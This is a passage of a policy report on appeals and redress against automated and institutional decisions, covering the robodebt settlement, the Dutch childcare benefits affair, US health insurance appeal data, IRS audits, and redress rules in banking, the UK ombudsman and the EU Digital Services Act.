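Running the settlement will cost an estimated A$56.9 million, or about A$490 for each person registered by March. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists the fixed payments for October 2026 to March 2027 and the first individual payments for mid-2028. The court expected the last individual payments by the end of July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

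### The return of payment cancellations

Australia has meanwhile had to repair another automated system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises jobseekers who fail to meet conditions such as keeping in touch with an employment service. In one quarter, according to Carney, it suspended the payments of 194,670 people, about 30% of those subject to it. They received the suspended money once they complied, but someone with no savings can miss rent or meals when a payment is late.

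In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department in charge was running the system contrary to law. Parliament had given officials discretion over whether to impose a sanction, but nobody had reprogrammed the software to reflect this. The consultancy Deloitte could not confirm that any part of the system was lawful. People who lost contact with their employment service had 28 days to reconnect before losing their payments, but the software counted from the day they lost contact instead of the day they were first notified. This put an estimated 310,000 people at risk of losing payments too early.

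The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paused the penalties and is restoring them in stages. On October 26, 2026, it resumed cancellations for failing to reconnect within four weeks, and it expects to restore the remaining penalties in early 2027. The department's head promised in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* to resume each penalty only once satisfied that the computer systems and decisions would comply with the law. However, a set of safeguards for automated decisions that Parliament had required since 2022 was still a draft when cancellations resumed.

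The department is searching its own records for the people it harmed who are most likely to qualify for compensation, and it began sending them invitations in October. This spares them the work of discovering the mistake, but they still have to apply to be paid.

### The Dutch affair: a risk score and a recovery rule

A harsh legal rule caused much of the harm in the Dutch childcare benefits affair, although people often blame an algorithm. From 2013, the tax authority, which paid the benefit, used a risk-scoring model to choose which applications its staff should check. The model considered whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The country's data protection authority later found that using nationality this way was unlawful and discriminatory.

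Parents had to document what they had paid for childcare. If a check found that they could not account for part of it, the tax authority could demand the whole year's benefit back. A parent who had received €12,000 but could not document a €300 payment might have to repay the full €12,000. The highest administrative court accepted this approach until October 2019.

A fairer model would have changed which parents faced these demands, but the demands would have been just as ruinous. A proportionate rule would have cut the debt in this example to no more than a few hundred euros, even for a parent the model had flagged unfairly, though she would still have had to search for her receipts. Staff also targeted many families without consulting a risk score, by investigating everyone who used a particular childcare agency.

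The Dutch tax authority wrongly labelled thousands of parents as fraudsters. Some divorced, and some lost custody of their children. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the affair in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

### What it cost to believe the parents

The Dutch government offered recognised victims a flat €30,000, around thirty times Australia's larger fixed payment, without asking them to prove a loss. Parents who had lost more could claim the rest with evidence, and those who disagreed with a decision could object. Objections built up faster than officials could deal with them, so many families waited years.

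In early 2020 the Dutch government set aside about €500 million for compensation. Within a few years, the estimated cost had passed €5 billion. The government had expected several thousand victims, but 44,000 people eventually received compensation, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). At €30,000 each, the flat payments alone come to €1.32 billion. Cancelled debts, additional damages, payments to children and administration account for much of the rest.

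In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 were not victims. NRC relied on seven people close to the operation and on internal emails and memos, and no official review of the individual files has confirmed its finding. If the report is right, at least €600 million went to people who did not qualify, and the government spent about €55,000 in flat payments for each genuine victim.

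The disputed cases concern what officials called stop letters. The government had decided that stopping a parent's benefit without sending such a letter was a form of bias, because it gave her no chance to show that she was not committing fraud. Parents who said they had never received one could therefore qualify. Officials warned from the beginning that the tax authority had records of sending letters to many of these people. NRC's sources said the responsible ministers knew of the records but blocked their use, partly because they feared appearing to mistreat the same parents again. Earlier in 2026, government auditors confirmed that the records existed and found no reason to doubt their accuracy.

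The finance ministry did not explicitly deny the report. It replied that nobody could reach a "well-founded conclusion" about the number of mistaken payments without reassessing every file. It also said there had been a "widely shared assumption" at the start that the letter records were incomplete, so the government had chosen to believe parents who said they had received nothing.

That assumption was understandable in 2020. An agency that has wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud can't expect anyone to trust its record-keeping. A record that it sent a letter doesn't prove the letter arrived, as DiJuana Davis's case in Tennessee shows. And a parent who received one may still have lost a whole year's benefit over a missing receipt, and so could have had a good claim on other grounds.

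But the government went further than reversing the burden of proof. It refused to look at the records, which made a parent's claim almost impossible to rebut. Under an ordinary reversed burden, it could have produced its copy of the letter and let her respond. Posner relied on the threat of losing to make a party produce its evidence, but that threat has no effect on a party that has already decided to concede.

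Even at €1,000 a file, checking all 44,000 files would have cost €44 million, about 7% of what NRC's figure implies the government wrongly paid. A stronger objection than cost is that checking takes time, and many genuine victims were deep in debt. But the government could have paid a smaller sum at once and the rest after a check. The mistake would be much harder to undo now, because recovering the money would mean sending thousands of parents a demand for €30,000 based on the tax authority's records.

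## Appeal statistics, surveys and experiments on who contests and who wins

American health insurance is a better guide to what people do about an ordinary refusal than inquiries and lawsuits, which deal with systems that have already failed badly. Insurers turn down millions of requests a year, some with the help of AI, and federal rules require many insurers to report how often people appeal. The figures don't separate refusals by software from refusals by staff, but the patient has to do much the same work to appeal either way.

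### How many refusals people appeal

Private Medicare Advantage plans cover more than half of the people in Medicare, the federal programme for older and disabled Americans. Nearly all of them require the insurer's approval before some kinds of care, known as prior authorization. The health policy organisation KFF analyses the insurers' reports each year. According to its *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), the plans refused 4.1 million requests in whole or in part, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those refusals, and the insurers at least partly reversed their decision in 80.7% of the appeals.

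People who buy their own insurance through HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace, appeal far less often. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers bills that insurers refused to pay after treatment. Of about 85 million refused claims from in-network doctors and hospitals, patients appealed at least 262,982, or roughly one in 320.

| Type of insurance | Refusals | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded at least partly |
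|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, requests before treatment, 2024 | 4.1 million | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Traditional Medicare, requests before treatment, 2022 | 72,000 | 6.4% | 28.7% |
| HealthCare.gov plans, claims after treatment, 2024 | 85 million | 0.3% | 34% to 37% |

The last row gives a range because KFF reports that insurers upheld 66% of appealed denials, but its two counts work out to 63%.

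Many of the marketplace refusals were probably not worth appealing. A quarter of the reasons insurers gave were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information, and only 5% concerned whether the treatment was medically necessary. If a doctor files a new claim and gets paid, the old one still counts as refused. The 0.3% appeal rate therefore understates how often people contest a refusal that costs them something.

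### What an 80% success rate leaves unknown

The 80.7% overturn rate for Medicare Advantage refusals covers only about 470,000 appeals. It doesn't show how often insurers wrongly refuse overall, which depends mostly on the other 3.6 million refusals that nobody appealed.

| If this share of the unappealed refusals would have been reversed | Share of all refusals open to reversal | Number |
|---|---|---|
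| None | 9% | 380,000 |
| 10% | 18% | 740,000 |
| 40% | 45% | 1.8 million |
| 80.7%, the same as those appealed | 81% | 3.3 million |

The first row counts every unchallenged refusal as correct, as the government did with its 3.3% figure in *Mathews*. The last row assumes that people choose which refusals to appeal more or less at random. The true figure is probably between the two, since a doctor is more likely to spend time on an appeal she expects to win.

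Between 2019 and 2024, the share of refusals that people appealed rose from 7.5% to 11.5%, while the success rate of appeals stayed above 80%. If people had been appealing the strongest cases first, the additional appeals should have been weaker and lowered the success rate. The continued high rate suggests that many good cases remain among the refusals nobody appeals. This is not conclusive, because insurers may have changed what they refuse over the same period.

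Differences between companies are also evidence against the idea that people appeal only when they have a strong case. Kaiser patients appealed the smallest share of refusals of any large insurer (1.6%), but they also won the smallest share of their appeals (51%). Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group, so its doctors may settle many disagreements before a formal refusal.

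As in *Mathews*, a successful appeal may reflect new evidence rather than a mistake in the refusal. An insurer that reviews its own refusal can also wrongly uphold it.

Newer figures look lower but measure something different. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 appeals succeeded 67% of the time in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans run by private insurers, and 43% in marketplace plans. These figures cover only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests. KFF also weighted each company by its number of members rather than its number of appeals, so a company with very few appeals can shift the average substantially. The fall from 80.7% to 67% therefore doesn't show that insurers became less willing to reverse their refusals. Medicare Advantage's rate may be higher than the others partly because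 an independent body automatically reviews any refusal those insurers uphold.

Whatever the true error rate, the insurer has a fairly clear incentive to refuse requests, because few refusals are appealed. If it wrongly refuses 100 requests, and patients appeal and win at the average rates, they will appeal 11 or 12 of the refusals and win nine. The other 91 patients will go without the care, pay for it themselves, or find another treatment.

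### Why people let a refusal stand

Surveys find that people challenge denials much more often than the insurers' records show. The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* draws on interviews with 4,589 privately insured adults under 65 between July and October 2025. One in five said that in the past year an insurer had refused care a doctor recommended for them or a family member, and about half of those had challenged the refusal.

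The gap between half and 0.3% exists largely because the two figures count different things. The survey asked about refusals that people noticed and remembered, which leaves out most duplicate claims and paperwork errors. People may also count a phone call as a challenge, while insurers record only formal appeals. In an earlier KFF survey, from 2023, one in ten insured adults who had had a problem with their insurance said they had filed a formal appeal.

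Among people who challenged a refusal of prior authorization, 30% got the care their doctor had recommended and another quarter got approval for something else. The insurer upheld the refusal in a third of cases. Of every 100 people refused care in advance, roughly 15 got the recommended care by challenging the refusal. Nearly 80% of those who had received a decision waited two weeks or more for it. A later payment can't undo the harm caused by delay. Among people refused in advance, 41% said that the refusal delayed their care, and 28% said that a health problem got worse.

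Many of those who did nothing thought that an appeal would make no difference. Others weren't sure that they had a right to appeal, or whom to contact. An earlier survey put numbers on the reasons, although for a slightly different problem, bills that people believed their insurance should have covered. Gupta (2024), in *Unforeseen Health Care Bills and Coverage Denials by Health Insurers*, reports that of those who didn't challenge such a bill:

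- 54% weren't sure they had the right to.
- 29% thought the amount too small to be worth the trouble.
- 25% didn't have time.
- 25% weren't sure whom to contact.

Only the people with small bills behave as economic theory assumes, by comparing the cost of contesting with what they stand to gain. Someone who doesn't know that she may object never makes the comparison, however strong her case. According to a Commonwealth Fund news release (2024), uncertainty about the right to object was most common among people on low and moderate incomes, people under 50, and Hispanic respondents. It reached 60% among those aged 19 to 34.

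Even people who know about the insurer's own appeal process often don't know what comes after it. In KFF's 2023 survey, 40% of consumers and 34% of marketplace customers believed they could take a refusal to a government agency or an independent medical expert. So it is unsurprising that marketplace patients sought outside review of only about 4% of the refusals that insurers upheld.

The Commonwealth Fund also ran focus groups with 45 people whose insurers had refused to cover their care. Some said their doctor's office had threatened to send the unpaid bill to debt collectors while the appeal was under way. Oscar, a man in his thirties, paid for his lab tests because he feared a dispute might hurt his credit. Neither the insurer nor the doctor had to cover the bill in the meantime, so the cost fell on him. John, who was recovering from shoulder surgery, suspected that his insurer initially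 refuses everyone to "see whether or not you'll actually fight them on it". He can't know that, but the appeal figures suggest that doing so would save an insurer money.

### What happens when somebody explains the rules

If ignorance is the main obstacle, a letter might remove it. The best test comes from unemployment insurance in Washington State, though it concerns claiming a benefit rather than contesting a refusal. McQuillan and Moore (2026), in *Barriers to Benefits*, worked with the state agency to identify 50,199 people whose hours had dropped sharply in the first half of 2024 and who had not applied. They sent a letter explaining who qualifies and how to apply to 41,199 of them, chosen at random, and nothing to the other 9,000.

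Two months later, 1.7% of the people without a letter had applied, and the letter raised that by 1.4 percentage points. It raised the share who received benefits by 0.4 points, from 1.0%. The campaign cost $41,000, or about a dollar a letter, close to what Florida expected to spend per person on its corrected Medicaid notices. The agency spent about $220 to find each additional recipient, who then collected roughly $7,000.

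The agency rejected 68% of those who applied because of the letter, compared with 36% of those who would have applied anyway. McQuillan and Moore conclude that the letter worked mainly by making it easier to learn how to apply, which attracts people with weak claims as well as strong ones. The theory of appeals predicts this effect when filing becomes easier.

But people were often rejected for reasons other than how they had lost their jobs. The share rejected because they had quit or been fired rose from 21% to 26%, which could be chance. The share rejected because they failed to prove that they were looking for work rose more clearly, from 5% to 18%. The agency also rejected more people without recording a reason, mostly because they hadn't answered its follow-up questions. The letter had made it easier to apply but not to meet the later requirements. McQuillan and Moore estimate that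 it saved an applicant the equivalent of $584 in one-off learning costs, while meeting the job-search requirement costs a recipient about $200 a week.

The letter helped poorly paid workers most, doubling the application rate in the lowest-paid quarter of the sample from 1.75% to 3.5%. Adding a sentence explaining that benefits depend on work history, not need, raised the application rate by another 0.4 percentage points, mostly among better-paid workers, though that result is statistically weaker.

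An agency's mistakes may also discourage people from ever applying. Auray and Fuller (2020), in *Eligibility, Experience Rating, and Take-Up*, compared American states from 2002 to 2015. On average, 73.4% of eligible unemployed people collected benefits, but the share was lower where the state improperly refused more claims. The pattern held after controlling for lasting differences between states, national changes from year to year, the level of benefits, and how hard it was to file.

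The study can't prove that wrong refusals caused the lower take-up, because a badly run agency might both refuse wrongly and put people off in other ways. If wrong refusals did lower take-up, some of the cost of errors falls on people who never received a decision and so aren't in any count of appeals. Auray and Fuller also fitted an economic model to the data, in which improper refusals accounted for 8% of workers' total cost of collecting benefits. Challenges from former employers, whose taxes rise when former staff claim, accounted for 41%.

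### When silence counts as an answer

Some systems penalise people who do not respond. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits claims for the Earned Income Tax Credit mostly by post. Its software compares returns with other data, gives suspicious ones a risk score, and uses that score to help choose which to audit. An audited taxpayer receives a letter asking for documents, such as a birth certificate or school records to prove that a child lives with her. She has 30 days to reply, and the IRS holds her refund until the audit is over. If she does not reply, the IRS sends more notices and after about six months refuses the whole credit.

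Guyton, Leibel and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of EITC Correspondence Audits on Low-Income Earners*, studied about 510,000 audits of earned income tax credit claims on returns for 2008 to 2015. The average credit was around $3,500 for employees, on total income of roughly $17,000, and $4,200 for the self-employed, on roughly $14,000. Slightly more than half of the audits ended with the credit refused because the letter never arrived or the taxpayer didn't respond. Over 90% ended with the loss of the whole credit.

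Like the insurers' 80.7%, that 90% isn't an error rate. The IRS accepted the claim, or the taxpayer signed a form agreeing that she wasn't entitled to it, in only 20% to 24% of audits. In most of the rest, nobody established whether the claim was valid. Many probably weren't, since the IRS had picked these returns from the riskiest 6%, and an earlier IRS study found that 43% to 50% of all claimants claimed too much. But a mother who moved house gets the same audit result as someone who claimed a child who doesn't exist.

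Guyton and colleagues compared these taxpayers with others who had similar risk scores but whom the IRS happened not to audit. In later years the audited people were less likely to claim the credit and less likely to file a tax return at all. They may have learned that they didn't qualify, or they may have been eligible but too frightened to claim money they were owed. Guyton and colleagues, most of whom worked for the IRS, say their data can't distinguish the two.

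*Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) finds that people generally report their taxes more accurately after a face-to-face audit, but that postal audits sometimes make later reporting worse. A plausible explanation is that people learn what they did wrong when they meet an auditor, but learn mainly that claiming is risky when they get a form letter.

Postal audits are popular because they are cheap for the IRS. *How Did We Get Here*, on the tax law blog Procedurally Taxing, reports that in 2019 an auditor spent an average of two hours on a postal audit of someone with an income under $50,000, compared with 41 hours on a field audit. The phone line for people under postal audit had a service level of only 40.7%. The taxpayer took no part in 35% of that year's audits of this income group. This is lower than the share in Guyton's study, which covered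 different years and only audits of the tax credit. Part of the saving comes from making taxpayers work out for themselves what the IRS wants.

### A trial of free legal help

An obvious remedy is to give people a lawyer. Most studies of whether this works compare people who had a lawyer with people who didn't, which is misleading because lawyers choose promising cases and determined clients find lawyers. In *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, Greiner and Pattanayak (2012) avoided this problem by randomly selecting which of 207 callers in the Boston area were offered representation between 2008 and 2010. The callers wanted help with unemployment appeals from the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, a respected office run by law students under supervision, which had more requests than it could handle.

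The win rate was 76% for those who got an offer and 72% for those who didn't. With so few cases, the difference (4.7 points before rounding) could easily be due to chance, though a real benefit of moderate size is still possible. Greiner and Pattanayak put the odds against an improvement of 15 points or more at about nineteen to one.

The offer's one clear effect was to slow decisions, which took 53 days in cases with an offer and 37 days in the others. About a third of the Bureau's clients had been wrongly refused benefits by the state and would go on to win. They received no benefits while they waited, so for many of them free legal help probably meant going longer without money and getting the same result.

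Greiner and Pattanayak suggest several reasons why good lawyers might not have changed the outcome. People who find and call a legal aid office may be unusually capable of speaking for themselves. The issues may also have been simple, or the judges used to people without lawyers. In these hearings, the judge asks many of the questions, and an employer who dismissed a worker has to prove that the reason disqualifies the worker from benefits. Almost half of the cases involved such a dismissal. Massachusetts had in effect already moved much of the work away from the claimant, leaving less for a lawyer to add.

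The trial also tested an offer of help from one office, not the use of a lawyer. Some people without an offer found a representative elsewhere, which would make any benefit look smaller. Greiner and Pattanayak could confirm only one effect of having a lawyer, the delay.

The result was different in housing cases. In an experiment at a Massachusetts district court described by LegalAidResearch, tenants facing eviction did better when offered full representation than when offered limited help, and the offer didn't add to the court's burden. A tenant has to defend herself, usually against a landlord who wants her out, so it makes sense that she needs an advocate more than a worker does at a hearing where the judge asks the questions. Funding lawyers probably helps most where the procedure leaves most of the work to the individual.

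### Whether human reviewers catch the software's mistakes

Appeal figures can't show how good reviewers are, because nobody knows the right answer in each case. In an experiment, the researcher knows the right answer or can at least vary the advice and see who follows it.

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked people recruited online to predict how risky it would be to release criminal defendants before trial. Some of them saw an algorithm's estimate first. Even with that advice, they predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone, and they were poor at judging when it was right. They also used the advice unevenly, raising their risk predictions for Black defendants and lowering them for white ones. If reviewers can't tell good outputs from bad ones, they will overturn some correct decisions and leave wrong ones in place, and no filing fee can then separate strong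 cases from weak ones.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) found no sign in the Netherlands that officials simply approve whatever a computer recommends, which is a common fear. In experiments with 605 and 904 people, participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In the larger experiment, however, they followed advice from either source more readily when it matched a stereotype about the ethnic group of the person it concerned. A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no such pattern. It took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the improvement may fade as officials forget the scandal.

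These experiments are only a partial guide to appeals because the participants were making a first decision with a computer's advice. A reviewer on appeal also hears from someone who says the decision is wrong and may have a document to prove it. A payslip that contradicts the software is much easier to judge than a risk score. The experiments are most relevant to systems in which a staff member looks over the output before it is issued and the affected person has no say.

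People seem to value the chance to object for its own sake. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, showed 267 people versions of an automated loan decision. A chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, and an explanation made people feel better informed. Human oversight made no detectable difference.

This is a problem for anyone who judges an appeal system by public satisfaction. The participants imagined a loan and didn't go through an appeal, so they rated having the option to appeal, not how well it worked. An operator could gain much of the same goodwill with an appeal process that rarely changes a decision. People who have been through an appeal are harder to please. In the Commonwealth Fund's focus groups, they described the process as confusing and slow, and several had lost trust in their insurer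 or doctor.

### Appeals written with AI

Language models can do some of the work of appealing. KFF notes that AI tools may help patients and doctors challenge a refused claim, and may prevent some refusals by catching administrative errors. A patient can get a competent draft of an appeal letter in minutes instead of spending an evening writing one. She can also use the model to find out that she has a right to appeal and where to send the letter, which would help the 54% who didn't know. The model can't supply a missing test result, and she still has to wait for a decision.

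Official data count appeals but don't record who or what wrote them, so the effect on caseloads is hard to measure. It could be large because so few people appeal now. If people appealed 3% of refused marketplace claims instead of 0.3%, insurers would face about 2.5 million appeals a year, nearly ten times as many as in 2024. Assuming each review costs $100, the increase would cost them around $230 million, or about 50 cents for each of the 451 million in-network claims they process a year.

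Whether the money would be well spent depends on the quality of the extra appeals, and the evidence on that is mixed. The letters in Washington State attracted applicants whom the agency rejected almost twice as often as the rest. In Medicare Advantage, appeals grew by half as a share of refusals and remained just as successful. The most likely explanation is that the two programs differed in how many people with good cases had not yet come forward. Making appeals easier should mostly bring in people who deserve to win if an operator makes many mistakes that nobody challenges, but it will bring in many hopeless letters if there are few such mistakes, as the credit bureaus say has happened to them.

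Operators are also automating. In January 2026 the federal government began testing AI and similar tools in six states to check requests for certain treatments in traditional Medicare. Medicare Advantage insurers already answer the typical non-urgent request within about a day, which KFF attributes partly to such technology. If software makes it easier both to deny requests and to appeal denials, patients could end up no better off, and doctors and reviewers could have far more paperwork.

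### Where the court cases disagree

The Massachusetts trial is evidence against paying for a lawyer at every simple hearing, but it has little bearing on the value of lawyers who investigate a whole system. The Boston claimants mostly had to explain how they lost a job, which they knew better than anyone. In the lawsuits over benefits software, lawyers were decisive. In Arkansas it took legal aid lawyers with access to the state's records to discover that a formula mishandled cerebral palsy, because the error was in code that no claimant had seen.

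Human involvement also looks better in Michigan's record than in the experiments. Fraud findings in which staff took part failed about half as often as those that software made alone, though the staff may have had easier cases. Improving on Michigan's software also didn't take much skill, because it was wrong most of the time, whereas the volunteers in Green and Chen's study were trying to improve on a system that already performed better than they did.

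Nearly all of this research also depends on people who answer letters, phones or questionnaires. The 2025 insurance survey interviewed people only in English and Spanish and excluded anyone aged 65 or over, the age group that makes up most of the Medicare Advantage figures. Its response rate was only 14.4% among households approached by post and 1.5% among people its researchers tried to call on prepaid mobile phones. People who ignore a survey about their insurance may well leave an insurer's refusal unchallenged too, so the true share of people who challenge a refusal is probably below half. The Boston trial included only people who had already called for help.

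The tax study is the exception, because the IRS has a record of everyone it audits, including those who never wrote back. Guyton and colleagues could therefore count the people who didn't respond, but they couldn't tell why. Finding out would require visiting a random sample of those people and checking whether they had been entitled to the money. The same method would work for the 3.6 million refusals that Medicare Advantage patients didn't appeal. Independent doctors could review a random sample of a few thousand, at the insurers' expense.

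## Redress systems that make the operator pay

Medicare Advantage patients do not appeal most refusals, but when they do, an insurer that upholds its own refusal must send the case to an independent reviewer, even if the patient does not ask. Other systems make operators bear different costs. American banks must lend customers the disputed money during a long investigation. British financial firms pay for the ombudsman who judges complaints against them, and online platforms in the European Union pay outside bodies to review their decisions. In each system, operators have also found ways to shift some of the cost back to the people contesting decisions.

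### Medicare Advantage: the insurer has to start the review

If a patient or doctor appeals and the insurer refuses again, in whole or in part, the insurer must assemble the case file and send it to a reviewer hired by the federal government. Missing the deadline for answering the appeal counts as another refusal, so the insurer must still send the file. In Michigan and Australia, by contrast, a failure to respond counted against the individual.

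People with marketplace insurance can also get an independent review, but they have to request it, usually within four months of the insurer's final refusal. The insurer pays the reviewer and must accept the result.

KFF's figures for 2024 imply that Medicare Advantage insurers fully upheld about 91,000 refusals on appeal, all of which should have gone to the independent reviewer without the patient asking. Marketplace insurers upheld roughly 174,000, and patients took about 7,000 of those (4%) to an outside reviewer. If Medicare Advantage patients had to ask, and did so at the same rate, the reviewer would see about 3,600 cases a year instead of 91,000. The 4% rate somewhat understates how often marketplace patients seek external review when it is available, because it mainly covers medical judgments and many of their refusals concern something else.

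Marketplace insurers pay for the reviewer but rarely have to, because so few patients ask for a review. Medicare Advantage insurers have to prepare every file, while taxpayers pay the reviewer. At this stage, who has to start the review seems to matter much more than who pays for it.

The rule does nothing for the 3.6 million refusals that nobody appealed. It also doesn't cover payment disputes between an insurer and a hospital in its network, so an insurer gains if it can classify a refusal as such a dispute. And when an insurer refuses a new treatment, the patient generally has to go without it until the reviewer decides.

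### Electronic payments: the bank lends the money back

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 gives consumers more protection while they wait for a dispute to be resolved. The Act and Regulation E, the federal rule that implements it, cover debit cards, cash machines and most other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts.

Suppose a woman's bank statement shows an $800 withdrawal that she didn't make. She has 60 days from the date the bank sent the statement to report the withdrawal, and can do so by phone. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E*, she must identify herself and her account, say why she thinks there is an error, and give the type, date and amount if she can. She doesn't have to enclose any documents, which most people need to win a credit-report dispute.

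The bank then has 10 business days to investigate. It can take up to 45 days from her report, or 90 in some cases, but only if it puts the $800 back in her account in the meantime, as BankersOnline's *Debit Card Fraud* explains. She must have full use of that money during the investigation, according to America's Credit Unions' *Provisional Credit under Regulation E*. If the bank finds an error, it has one business day to correct it. If it finds none, it can take the money back, but it must explain its findings in writing and let her see the documents it relied on.

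This provisional credit makes the bank bear the cost of its own delay, as *Goldberg* did with the state. The bank also risks a dishonest customer spending the money and disappearing.

The Act also puts the burden of proof on the bank, which must show that the customer authorised the transfer if the dispute reaches court. This spares her from having to prove that she did not authorise it, and it makes sense because the bank holds the security logs and camera footage.

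The main way for an operator to avoid paying is to classify the loss as authorised. Suppose a caller posing as the bank's fraud department deceives two customers. One reads out her password, and he moves $800 out of her account. The other follows his instructions and sends him $800 herself. The first transfer is unauthorised because someone else made it, so the bank normally has to refund her. The second is authorised because the customer made it herself, so she bears the whole loss.

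The bank makes this classification itself, at least at first, and saves $800 if it decides that the customer made the transfer. A customer who disagrees has to sue. If she wins, the Act lets her recover her lawyer's fees, much as credit reporting law does. She can also recover triple damages if the bank neither credited her account in time nor investigated in good faith. Even so, she may have trouble finding a lawyer to take a case over $800.

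Britain has partly closed this gap. Since October 2024, its banks have had to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into making a domestic transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The bank that received the money pays half, which gives it a reason to look for fraudsters among its own customers.

American banks also push some of the work back onto customers. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Under Regulation E* lists practices that can delay an investigation:

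- Telling the customer to visit a branch to complete her report.
- Asking her to try the merchant first.
- Requiring a notarised affidavit.
- Saying that she must file a police report.

The same article discusses banks that extend the investigation without providing the credit. A bank may also legally ask a customer who phoned to confirm her report in writing within 10 business days. If she doesn't, the bank no longer owes her the provisional credit, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Billing Error Procedures*, although it must still investigate. Customers who phoned because they find letters difficult are probably the most likely to lose the credit this way.

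Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Top Federal Reserve System Violations in 2024* lists these error-resolution rules among those that banks broke most often. Nearly half a century after Congress passed the Act, some banks still need examiners to make them follow it. But the list doesn't show what share of customers the violations affect.

### The Financial Ombudsman Service: free to the consumer

In the UK, a person with a complaint about a bank, insurer or lender first takes it to the firm, which normally has eight weeks to answer. If she is dissatisfied, she can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, a public body that investigates and decides what would be fair. The firm must obey the decision if she accepts it, and she can still go to court if she doesn't.

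Consumers pay nothing to use the Financial Ombudsman Service. Since April 1, 2026, its fees have depended on the result only when a professional representative, such as a claims management company, brings the case.

| Who brought the complaint, and who won | Firm pays | Representative pays |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer herself, either result | £680 | Not applicable |
| Representative, consumer won | £680 | £80 |
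| Representative, firm won | £500 | £260 |

The Financial Ombudsman Service gives each firm and each representative an allowance of £2,000 a year before they have to pay. The allowance replaced a number of free cases, and it covers nearly three cases for a firm.

The fee gives firms a reason to settle small complaints. A firm that refuses to refund a £300 charge risks a £680 fee on top of the refund, so settling saves it money even if it thinks it would win. This protects people with small, valid complaints but also rewards some people with bad ones.

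The Ombudsman has upheld roughly a third of complaints in recent years, so firms win most of the time. A claims company could once submit hundreds of weak complaints for free, while the firms paid a fee on each. In its *Plans and Budget Consultation 2025/26*, the Ombudsman justified charging representatives on the "polluter pays" principle, which had previously applied only to the firms.

The charge discourages small claims as well as weak ones. Suppose a representative keeps 25% of any compensation and has used up its allowance. It earns £250 if it wins a £1,000 claim, so after the Ombudsman's charges it can expect to make money only if its chance of winning is above about 60%. On a £3,000 claim the threshold is 28%. A consumer with a good £500 claim can still complain for free, but she may have to write the complaint herself.

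Complaints have fallen since the charges began. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Plans and Budget 2026/27* forecasts 199,000 new complaints in 2026/27, compared with 210,000 the year before. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FOS 2026/27 Plans and Budget* (2026), representatives are bringing fewer cases, with better evidence. But disputes over commission on car loans also fell, so the charges explain only part of the decline, and the totals don't show how many of the complaints no longer brought had merit.

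Firms that people don't complain about also help fund the Ombudsman, through an industry levy. A&O Shearman's *UK FOS final plans and budget for 2026/27* puts the levy at £86 million and the number of cases the Ombudsman plans to resolve in the year at 266,500. If every case brought in the full £680, case fees would raise about £181 million, and the levy would be about a third of the combined total.

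### The EU's Digital Services Act: paying without complying

The Digital Services Act (DSA) applies a similar idea to online platforms, which use software to remove posts and suspend accounts on a vast scale. Losing a post usually matters less than losing a benefit, but a suspension can cut off a shopkeeper or performer from her income. Under Article 20, platforms must accept complaints free of charge and can't rely entirely on software to decide them.

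The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users used this right to appeal 165 million decisions internally, and that platforms reversed 30% of them. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 and finds that platforms reversed 39% of the 45.3 million complaints for which they disclosed a result.

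YouTube reversed 9.6% of the decisions people complained about, TikTok 46.2% and the online shop SHEIN 93.5%. A company that reverses more than nine in ten is probably using complaints as a cheap substitute for checking its decisions beforehand. People can complain for free, but in doing so they carry out some of the company's quality control.

Platforms may also suspend people who repeatedly file plainly unfounded complaints. They did so 1.65 million times in those six months, and YouTube accounted for 1.52 million of them. YouTube may attract more unfounded complaints than other platforms, or it may be stricter. YouTube decides both whether a complaint is unfounded and whether someone has filed too many, so its figures can't show which explanation is right.

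Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an outside body certified by a national regulator. According to the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, the platform bears all the fees if the user wins. In practice it pays either way. Under ADR Center's *Service Fees*, one Italian body charges a platform:

- Nothing if the complaint is inadmissible.
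- €250 if the platform gives way or settles before a decision.
- €500 for a standard decision.
- Up to €1,500 for a complex one.

Few people take their dispute to an outside body. Maynard counted 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, or about one for every 1,800 complaints that platforms had rejected internally. The bodies decided 7,770 and found against the platform in 85.5% of them. In the first half of the year, by the Commission's count, they had overturned the platform's decision in only 52% of closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The difference is probably because platforms lost many cases by default, rather than because they became so much worse in six months.

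Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) records that the Ireland-based Centre received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026 and could accept about half of them. The Centre asks the platform for the disputed content, and if nothing arrives within 30 days, it may decide in the user's favour without seeing the content.

| Result | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
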